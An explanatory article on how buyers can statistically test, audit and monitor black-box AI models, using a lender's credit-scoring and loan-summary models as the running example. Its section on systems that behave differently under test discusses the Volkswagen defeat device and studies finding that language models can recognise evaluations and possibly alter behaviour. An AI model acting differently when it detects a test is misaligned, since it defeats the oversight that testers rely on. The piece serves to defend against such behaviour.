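(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

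The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 3,000 files with no failures, the limit is 0.1%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million files. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Safety engineers use the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. For software that acts only on demand, the highest safety level requires 300,000 demands without a failure at 95% confidence, or 460,000 at 99%. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records match a description, uses 90% confidence, so its limit is 2.3/*n*.

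Some standard statistical tools are misleading when every query passes. A bootstrap, for example, estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, so if all 3,000 are passes, every resample contains only passes. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that the resulting interval for the failure rate runs from zero to zero, which would wrongly suggest that the model can't fail.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a clean result would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. To give that probability, the tester needs a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests.

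### What invalidates the bound

The 3,000 files might come from 300 borrowers with ten files each. If the model handles all of a borrower's files alike, the tester has only 300 independent tests, and the limit is 1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study this problem for nuclear plants and for autonomous vehicles, which can make a string of mistakes when driving conditions suddenly change. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a record without failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few, probably because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in clusters.

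The bound also applies only to the mix of files tested. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 test files were long, but 40% of the files in use will be. A clean result on 150 files limits the failure rate for long files to about 2%, so long files alone could cause failures in about 0.8% of all cases. In general, if no kind of file is more than *k* times as common in use as in the tests, the limit rises by at most a factor of *k*, which is 8 here. If the tests left out some kind of file, there is no such limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

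An unreliable oracle weakens the result too. If the reviewer notices only 60% of omissions, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.17%, and if the reviewer always overlooks a certain kind of omission, no number of tests can put a limit on it. In a 2011 review of their earlier paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini observe that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the test software and the oracle then matter more. If there is a 1% chance that the test software passes everything, no number of clean results can raise the lender's confidence much above 99%.

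Failure records can also be too vague. Some logs show when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that even assessors who tried to use such logs cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

Finally, the tester must not use the results to choose which tests to count. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and after every failure the vendor makes a change that leaves that rate the same and the tester restarts the count from zero. The tester will still eventually see 3,000 passes in a row, after about 19,000 tests on average.

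### Stopping when the results look good

Testers want to look at results as they arrive and stop when they have seen enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on the probability that the next test will reveal a failure mode not seen before, and it remains valid however often the tester looks. This limit suits a lender that has already found some failures and arranged for staff to catch them.

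The classic estimate of this probability, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of failure modes seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 2,000 summaries contain ten omitted payments, one wrong currency and one mix-up of two borrowers, the estimate is 2/2,000, or 0.1%.

Li and colleagues' method works like a gambler who bets against the claim that the probability is at least *u*. The gambler starts with 1, and each test multiplies the gambler's money by

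1 + λ(*u* − *X*)

where *X* is 1 if the test reveals a new failure mode and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence against the claim, whenever it happens. With λ = 1 and *u* = 0.1%, each clean test multiplies the money by 1.001, and it reaches 20 after about 3,000 clean tests, as in the simple bound. But a single new failure mode would leave the gambler with a thousandth of the money. Li and colleagues therefore spread it over many bet sizes and starting times, which takes more tests but allows recovery after a discovery.

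The method also extends to a test mix that differs from actual use, and to cheap automated judges that people check only some of the time. On records of real sessions with coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing estimate corrected for repeated looks at the data.

### Rare regions and exhaustive coverage

A model can have a low average failure rate and still fail every time for a few people. Suppose it fails on every file exported from one outdated computer system, and these make up 1 in 10,000 files. The probability that a random sample of 10,000 files contains none of them is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The lender would then correctly report an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, but every borrower with such a file would get a faulty summary. The lender would need to sample 30,000 random files to have a 95% chance of including even one.

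Language models do fail in this concentrated way. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small models on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be varied. In one problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In one of these cases, the model calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. On other problems, a single value accounted for 86% of the second model's failures and 81% of the third's.

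Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer queries to estimate failure rates with importance sampling than with random sampling, but they reported results only for combinations of model and problem that had already produced enough failures to study. If a tester suspects a particular region before seeing any failures there, 3,000 tests in that region without a failure put an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate. Doing the same for ten regions takes 30,000 tests.

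Testing every possible input would avoid the need for probabilities. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, note that an auditor who tests every input of a deterministic model knows exactly how it behaves. But a model with just 25 yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, combinations, and the lender's 10,000 queries would cover 0.03% of them. Testing them all at ten queries a second would take 39 days, and ten more yes-or-no inputs would increase that to 109 years.

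Tests that don't cover every possible input can't prove how a model will behave on the untested ones, because a model could pass every test and fail on everything else. If the test inputs are sampled at random, clean results make it unlikely that failures are common, but they can't establish what the model will do with a particular untested input.

### Assumptions that permit extrapolation

To predict the output for an untested input, the tester must assume something about how outputs at different inputs are related. One useful assumption is monotonicity. If the predicted risk never falls as the debt ratio rises, and an applicant with a ratio of 0.60 scores 8%, the same applicant would score at most 8% at every lower ratio. If the lender refuses only applicants who score above 10%, the tester knows from one query that it would not refuse this applicant at any of those ratios.

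The tester could also assume a limit on the slope, for example that the log-odds of default can't change by more than 5 per unit of debt ratio. Suppose the tester queries the model about one applicant at 51 debt ratios from 0 to 1, spaced 0.02 apart. Every ratio in that range is within 0.01 of a tested one, so its log-odds are within 0.05 of a known value. The number of queries grows quickly with more inputs, since a grid of 51 values for each of the lender's four numerical inputs has 6.8 million points.

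Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such continuity holds for software. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 40 tonnes can be fairly sure that it will carry 20, but software fails when particular events combine, rather than when some identifiable stress grows too large. Machine-learning models vary in how continuous they are. A decision tree's output, for example, jumps wherever the tree splits the data.

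Knowing the class of the model lets a tester extrapolate the most. If the log-odds are a constant plus a weighted sum of the four numerical inputs, a tester can work out the whole formula for one employment type and postcode from five well-chosen queries. If the vendor's model is more complicated, the resulting formula will have the wrong form.

Queries can refute all three assumptions. A single pair of scores in which more debt lowers the risk disproves monotonicity. A jump of 0.69 in log-odds between ratios of 0.44 and 0.46 implies a slope of at least 34, which disproves a slope limit of 5. A sixth query that doesn't fit the formula disproves the model class. But queries can't confirm the assumptions, because a violation could always lie between the tested inputs. Finding no violations in 3,000 random pairs limits the share of pairs that break the debt rule to 0.1%, but it doesn't prove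 that no pair breaks it. The best evidence for that comes from outside the tests. For instance, the vendor may have built the model so that its score can't fall as debt rises, and the lender can ask for a warranty that it did.

Testers can also use assumptions to extend results from a few queries to many. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of prompts, and used this to forecast risks at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Counting failures after release could prove such a forecast wrong. Even if the forecast were right, the pattern might not hold for larger numbers of queries.

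### Auditing as hypothesis testing

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of whether a model *f* meets a requirement, which they write as *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. If the lender allows a failure rate of at most 0.1%, *g*(*f*) is the failure rate minus 0.001. The auditor presumes either that the model meets the requirement or that it does not, and abandons that hypothesis only if the evidence against it is strong. The choice of presumption therefore determines who bears the burden of proof.

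The auditor's initial presumption can determine the result. If the limit is a failure rate of 0.1%, then with 3,000 random tests and a 5% risk of error, an auditor who presumes that the model complies needs at least seven failures to conclude otherwise. An auditor who presumes that it doesn't comply will pass it only if there are no failures. With one to six failures, both auditors keep their presumptions, so the model passes one audit and fails the other. With 500 tests, the second auditor could never pass the model, because a model with a 0.1% failure rate would still have a 61% chance of a clean result. Restricting queries therefore helps the vendor under the first presumption and hurts it under the second. The second suits a buyer better because it gives the vendor a reason to allow more tests.

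Some requirements can't be checked by any query-based audit. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls a property testable if two models that give the same output for every input must also agree on the property. Whether the postcode affects decisions is testable, but whether the vendor had permission to use its training data isn't, because a model trained with permission could give identical outputs.

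For a testable property, the number of queries an auditor makes before reaching a verdict is the query complexity. Yadav and colleagues consider counterfactual probes of one feature, such as postcode, and measure the share of pairs that receive different decisions. They require the auditor to detect an effect with probability at least 1 − δ if the share exceeds ε, and never to report one if the share is zero. Between zero and ε, they require nothing. Random testing achieves this with about

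(1/ε) × ln(1/δ) pairs

With ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, that is 3,000 pairs, the same number as in the zero-failure bound.

If an auditor knows that the model is a linear classifier, which approves or refuses applications according to a weighted sum of *d* inputs, the number of queries needed is proportional to *d* × log(1/ε). Halving ε then adds only a few queries per input instead of doubling the total. If the vendor also returns the most similar application that would have received the opposite decision, one query is enough. The difference between the two applications is proportional to the model's weights, so an input that doesn't change has zero weight. These savings disappear if the model isn't linear.

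The same trade-off appears when an auditor measures gaps between groups. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, define the gap as the largest difference in average output between any two groups:

μ = max over groups *i*, *j* of (E[*h*(*X*) | group *i*] − E[*h*(*X*) | group *j*])

where *h*(*X*) is the model's output for a random person *X*. Estimating the gap between two groups directly, to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, takes about 4,800 queries per group if the model approves roughly half of the applicants.

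Ajarra and Basu instead use an adaptive method that learns a simplified description of where the model treats groups differently and picks the queries that should be most informative about those differences. Their upper bound on the number of queries depends on *s*, a measure of how complicated the differences between groups can be. If the non-adaptive version needs 5,000 queries and *s* is 20, the bound is about 230, ignoring constant factors. If *s* is as large as 5,000, the adaptive method saves nothing. To calculate *s*, the auditor has to know what class of model the vendor uses, which a buyer with black-box access may not know.

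### The argument about ultra-high reliability

Engineers debated the limits of testing long before the current generation of AI models. In civil aviation, the usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This isn't excessive: even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini argued that no one could show by testing that complex software meets this standard. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours of operation without failure, they calculated the probability of surviving another *t* hours as

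*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is only one half. An even chance of a billion hours without a failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion and examined a popular way around it, in which several teams each write a version of the program and the system follows the majority. Suppose three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if programmers tend to make the same mistakes, the true rate could be once in 100,000 hours, and a year of testing would have only about an 8% chance of revealing it. In a well-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran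 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Experiments can therefore refute independence, but can't confirm it at the very low failure rates where engineers need it.

Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve the problem either, because testing finds the common faults first. In one set of records that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing the average time between failures 3.6-fold took nearly 12 times as much total testing.

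Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. By their calculation, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of tests, but one that receives a single input a month would need 16 days. A lender is closer to the second case. If it scores 50,000 applications a year and wants to average no more than one failure a year, it needs 150,000 tests without a failure. Running that many tests is expensive but possible. Finding an oracle that can judge 150,000 outputs is harder.

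Other researchers have tried to reduce the testing needed by using prior knowledge. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only part of a prior, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, and the analysis then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. In the simplest case, this assessor needs about 830 tests without a failure to become 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 3,270, and one who starts with 10% needs about 5,700. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that strong prior confidence could make testing autonomous vehicles feasible.

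A buyer with black-box access has few sources of prior confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all *n* of a developer's earlier products met a requirement, the next one will meet it with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), assuming nothing else is known. Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92%, if the new product is similar to the old ones. That might be enough for the lender, but not for an aircraft. Salako and Zhao add that if the assessor starts with too little confidence and doubts that the tests are independent, further failure-free results can eventually lower that confidence.

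Another option is to gather evidence while the model is in use. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer first releases a few vehicles and expands the fleet as evidence of safe operation accumulates. The lender could start by using the model only for small loans.

Daniels and Tudor object to the statistics themselves, even for modest claims, because software doesn't have a constant probability of failure. A program with a faulty counter can work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles leap days could run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 and fail on 29 February 2020. The counter example matters less for the lender's credit score, which has no memory, because random sampling of applications makes the results random even if the model is deterministic. The leap-day example applies to any model whose inputs change over time. A tester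 who thinks of this problem can send applications dated 29 February.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. In their 1993 paper, they also recommend designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines at the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well its developers had built it, and plants also relied on separate safety mechanisms. A lender can do something similar by having staff read the full file before approving a large loan, so that a borrower likely to miss payments gets the loan only if both the model and a person overlook the risk.

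## When the deployed model differs from the tested one

Test results apply to the lender's real decisions only if the system in use behaves like the tested one. The vendor may change the model after the tests, or the lender's software may prepare inputs and use outputs differently from the tester's. A model may also behave differently because someone is testing it.

### Changes and faults on the vendor's side

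A language model behind an API can change while its name stays the same. The vendor might train it further, store its weights at lower precision to save money, or edit the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request). New serving software, which runs the model and returns its answers, can alter the output even if the weights don't change.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one serving fault. From 5 August 2025, the company's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. The fault affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent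 to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the fault, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. A buyer could easily have missed it too, because when 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a batch of 100 test queries has a 45% chance of containing none of them.

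Some changes are deliberate. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model, released in June 2026, gave weakened answers to requests about developing cutting-edge AI models, with no notice to the user. Anthropic had mentioned the restriction in a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company made the restriction visible after researchers complained.

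Smaller changes seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, whose users might expect more stability. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. Of four providers asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

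### Sentinel queries

A sentinel query is a fixed input that the buyer resends regularly to see whether the output has changed. On the day of validation, the tester stores the scores of 300 past applications, and later sends the same applications again. A conventional credit score has no randomness, so any difference means that something has changed. If the change affects a random 1% of applications, 300 sentinels have a 95% chance of including at least one affected application. The tester should also include applications from known failure modes and from both sides of any jump in the score. Sending 300 queries every night would use up a 10,000-query allowance in about a month, so the lender should negotiate a separate allowance for monitoring.

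A language model's output varies even when nothing has changed, so the tester has to compare distributions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* does this by sending the single letter "x" and recording the log-probabilities of the first token of the answer. For *n* tokens, the difference between two periods is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*ā*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ − *ā*ᵢ⁽²⁾|

where *ā*ᵢ is the average log-probability of token *i* in each period. On small open models that the researchers had altered on purpose, the method distinguished changed from unchanged models with an AUC of 0.915. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But the method works only where the vendor returns log-probabilities.

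*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its answers. The method relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the answer. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero. An unchanged model still returns sometimes one token and sometimes the other, because of rounding and small variations in the computation. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, so the model returns only one of them. To find border inputs, the researchers sent very short prompts three times each and kept those that produced different answers. They found border inputs this way on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

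If a model is equally likely to output either of two tokens, it will give the same one *n* times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. Treating identical outputs as a sign of change would therefore cause a false alarm 25% of the time with three samples of one prompt, and 0.2% of the time with ten. Chauvin and colleagues instead sent five prompts three times each and compared how often each token appeared. This method detected changes to open models with an AUC of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for the best older text-only method at a similar cost.

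They then checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A buyer who hadn't read the changelog would not have known that the answers came from a model it had never tested.

### False alarms and delay

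A monitor that runs every night has a new chance of a false alarm every night. Suppose the lender's nightly statistic *z* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 while the model stays the same, and a change raises the mean to 2. A stricter alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect the change. The lender can reduce the delay by adding up evidence over several nights in a CUSUM chart:

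*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − 1)

The total *C* stays near zero while the model is unchanged and climbs by about 1 a night after the change.

| Alarm when | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| *z* exceeds 2 | 44 nights | 2 nights |
| *z* exceeds 3 | about 2 years | 6 nights |
| *C* exceeds 2.5 | about 2 years | 3 nights |

Researchers who monitor many endpoints need very strict rules for reporting a change. The log-probability study's 189 endpoints had a combined 42.8 years of hourly observations, and a test at the 5% level would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms. The study therefore reported a change only when *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above a fixed minimum. Chauvin and colleagues counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, so their rule would exclude a fault that the vendor corrected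 in two days.

The lender should treat an alarm as a reason to rerun its validation tests, not as proof that the model has become worse, because these methods can detect changes far too small to matter to a buyer. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the model is unchanged, because some changes affect only certain inputs. The letter "x", for example, would not have triggered Fable 5's restriction on AI development. Other filters reacted to harmless questions. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking the model "What is protein?" the day after its release triggered a switch to a less capable model. The lender's sentinels should therefore include complete loan files as well as short prompts.

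### Tests of whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question of whether two endpoints serve the same model as a two-sample test. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model running on the tester's own computer. Let *k* count the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

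MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

where *y* and *y*′ are answers from the reference and *z* and *z*′ are answers from the API. Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, but an answer from the reference and one from the API agree at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the distance is at least 6.

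With an average of ten answers for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it usually detected models with reduced precision or an added watermark. It detected the mildest reduction, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, much less often. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights.

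A vendor that recognised the test prompts could answer them with the genuine model and serve a cheaper one to everyone else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to avoid recognisable query patterns. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the method takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the genuine model, then ranks the API's answer among them by its likelihood under the local copy. If both are the same model, every rank is equally likely.

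A vendor could also replace only some of the answers, and honest vendors make this hard to detect because they choose different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026) separates the two by calculating how surprising each answer is to a local copy of the advertised model:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t* (minus its log-probability), *H*ₜ is the expected surprise under the model, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. Honest settings tend to shift *z* for all answers together, so the method first adjusts the temperature to bring the average *z* close to zero. It then counts the answers with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

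API-TAIL had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints for two open models. When simulated vendors replaced 10% of answers, it detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The two older tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same honest settings, detected none of the main substitutions in the short-answer experiments. However, with typical user settings, API-TAIL detected an older Qwen model from one provider 69% of the time but never detected the same model from the developer's own platform. Even when that platform's answers made up 25% of the total, the detection rate was only 7%.

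Both of these newer methods need a local copy of the model, so they work only for models with public weights. A lender that rents a closed model can still run the two-sample test against answers it stored on the day of validation. The result shows whether the model has changed since that day, but not whether the vendor was supplying the advertised model to begin with.

### Pinned versions and notice of changes

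The simplest protection is a pinned version, a model with a dated name that the vendor promises not to change, though the promise may not cover everything. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026), an opinion piece, cites research by La Malfa and colleagues, who warn that vendors retire models on short schedules and alter the serving software behind an unchanged name. It also cites a 2024 study by Ma, Yang and Kästner in which 58.8% of prompt-model combinations lost accuracy after an API update. An update that improves a model on average can therefore still harm a buyer whose prompts suited the old version.

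The contract should define a change broadly enough to include the weights, default settings, system prompt, safety filters and serving software. Otherwise a vendor could make any of the changes described above without breaching the contract. The lender should also ask for advance notice and for a period in which both versions are available, long enough to move to the new one. In an October 2026 VentureBeat survey, reported in Playtech's *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un*, 70% of companies that had replaced the model inside a working system needed at least several weeks of extra technical work, and 36% needed more than a month. In 45% of cases the new model performed worse, or the company had to rebuild part of the application or return to the old model.

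During the overlap, the lender can run the new version in shadow, like the silent test of a new score described earlier, while staff keep using the old version's output. If the two versions produce different decisions on 40 of 3,000 applications, staff can read those 40 files closely. Staff can identify the affected applicants this way long before any of them could default, although the comparison doesn't show which version is right.

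### Differences in the buyer's own pipeline

Even if the vendor changes nothing, the lender may use a different system from the one it tested. Suppose the tester sends annual incomes to the credit-scoring model, but the lender's software sends monthly ones. An applicant who earns 42,000 a year then appears to earn 3,500, and the model returns a plausible but wrong score.

A threshold can go wrong in the same way. If the vendor's scores double the true odds of default, the tester might correct them and recommend refusing everyone above a corrected risk of 10%. If the lender's software applies that limit to the uncorrected scores, it will refuse everyone with a true risk above about 5.3%. With the model that summarises loan files, the tester might send whole files, while the lender's software sends only the passages that a search retrieves. A missed payment on a page that the search leaves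 out can't appear in the summary.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows that a small addition to a prompt can affect performance. On 16 April 2026, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Broader testing later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. The API was unaffected, so a buyer who had tested the model through the API would not have found this fault in Claude Code.

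The same report describes a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. Human reviewers and automated tests missed it, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic to reproduce. In response, the company promised that more of its staff would use the exact version customers receive.

A buyer can also substitute models without meaning to. Many companies route their requests through a gateway, which switches to another model when the first one returns an error. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out that gateways handle errors well but record a poor answer as a success. The lender should log which model and version produced each answer, along with the full prompt and settings, and test the backup model as thoroughly as the main one.

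The tester can find mismatches by entering test applications through the same forms and software that handle real ones, and by comparing the exact text or numbers that each set-up sends to the model. That comparison would reveal the monthly incomes even if none of the resulting scores looked strange. The tester should also use the same supplier as the deployed system. During the 2025 routing fault, misrouted requests peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own platform but at only 0.18% on Amazon's.

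### Systems that behave differently under test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had equipped its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test, it switched the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the difference by measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment.

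More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the software, because the cars passed them. A credit-score vendor's software could similarly recognise a test account or a sudden batch of identical applications and respond differently. The lender can guard against this by sending test applications through its normal account, at a normal rate and mixed with real ones. It should first get the vendor's agreement to send invented applicants, so that they don't end up in anyone's credit records.

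A language model may recognise a test without being programmed to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use. For each record, the models answered up to five yes-or-no questions about whether it was a test. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best, and vendors have since released stronger models.

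These figures measure how well the models could recognise tests when asked. The questions prompted them to think about testing, which they might not have done otherwise, and the experiment didn't examine whether recognising a test would change their behaviour. The results also depended on which model had produced each real-use record. This accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, because some models' writing looks more like ordinary use than others'. Disguising the tests also made them much harder to recognise in the name-swap audit described earlier.

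A model's activations may distinguish test prompts from real ones even when its answers show no sign of this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models and found that their internal activations separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test prompts contained no sign that the model recognised a test, and the activations were poor predictors of which answers contained one. A buyer with black-box access would see only the rare explicit remarks.

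There is some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the activations associated with this recognition changed how models behaved on safety-related tasks. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because its outputs so often referred to being tested that the results would have been unreliable. In theory, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no tester could find with a practical number of queries alone.

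An ordinary buyer's best defence is to make tests resemble real work. A lender, for example, can test with past loan files, the production prompt and its usual account, then compare the results with those in live use. Suppose reviewers find that the model's summaries leave out missed payments in 4 of 1,000 test files but 15 of 1,000 live ones. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The lender can then rerun the live files through the test set-up. If the omissions mostly disappear, something about the set-up is responsible, such as a different prompt or the model recognising a test. If they remain, the live files are probably harder than the test files.

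### Monitoring after purchase

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* argues that testing should continue for as long as a system is in use, and lists six areas to monitor, taken from a NIST report. They include the model's performance, how people use the outputs, and whether the surrounding infrastructure works. For the lender, monitoring how people use the outputs means checking whether staff still open the loan files or have begun to rely on the summaries alone.

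A small, regular sample is enough to catch a large decline. If the model normally omits a missed payment from 1% of summaries, the lender could check 50 random live summaries a week and investigate whenever it finds three or more omissions. This rule would cause a false alarm about once every 72 weeks. If the omission rate rose to 5%, the lender would notice after about two weeks on average.

Defaults take much longer to appear, so the lender can monitor the distribution of credit scores in the meantime. If the average predicted risk rises from 8% to 10%, the lender can check whether the scores of the sentinel applications have risen too. If they have, the vendor has probably changed the model; if not, a change in the applicants or in the lender's own software is more likely.

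## How well query-only testing finds faults, and what deeper access adds

A tester who finds faults in a vendor's model doesn't know how many remain, so researchers measure how well a testing method works by planting faults and counting how many a tester finds. In these experiments, query-only tests have done very well on small clinical models and much worse on language models with hidden behaviours.

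### Faults planted in stroke models

The experiment closest to the lender's situation is the November 2026 audit of stroke models by Liu and Yang, whose surrogates came up earlier. They used patient records from a large international trial to train eight models, four types for each of two outcomes. They then made three copies of each model and planted one fault in every copy, which gave 24 faulty models and 8 clean ones. The faults were of three kinds:

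- The copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their field of vision, by 1 unit of log-odds. These subgroups contained 6–13% of patients.
- The copy reversed the effect of an established risk factor.
- The predicted risk jumped up or down by 1 unit of log-odds above a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

A drop of 1 unit turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. For the reversals, the faulty model's log-odds were

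*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − 2[*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*_ref)]

where *f* is the original model and *x*_ref is the same patient with the risk factor at its reference value. If drowsiness adds 0.8 to a patient's log-odds in the original, it subtracts 0.8 in the copy.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It wrote short programs that sent data on invented patients to the audited model and received log-odds. A typical audit took 12 such calls and 16 minutes. The prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for but didn't mention planted faults, and was the same for clean and faulty copies. A program then judged the reports by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

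GPT-6 Astra audited each of 24 faulty models three times and found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 audits (96%). All three misses were on the same model. Because the three audits of a model always had the same outcome, the result amounts to finding 23 of 24 faults, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. Paying for three audits instead of one would not have made a buyer more likely to find the fault.

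In the missed case, a visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are) lowered the predicted risk of death instead of raising it. This reversal was the smallest, with an average effect of 0.29 in the original model, compared with at least 0.44 for the others. GPT-6 Astra may not have recognised the effect as medically wrong. It probably had enough data, since even a small effect is easy to measure when a model returns the same output every time.

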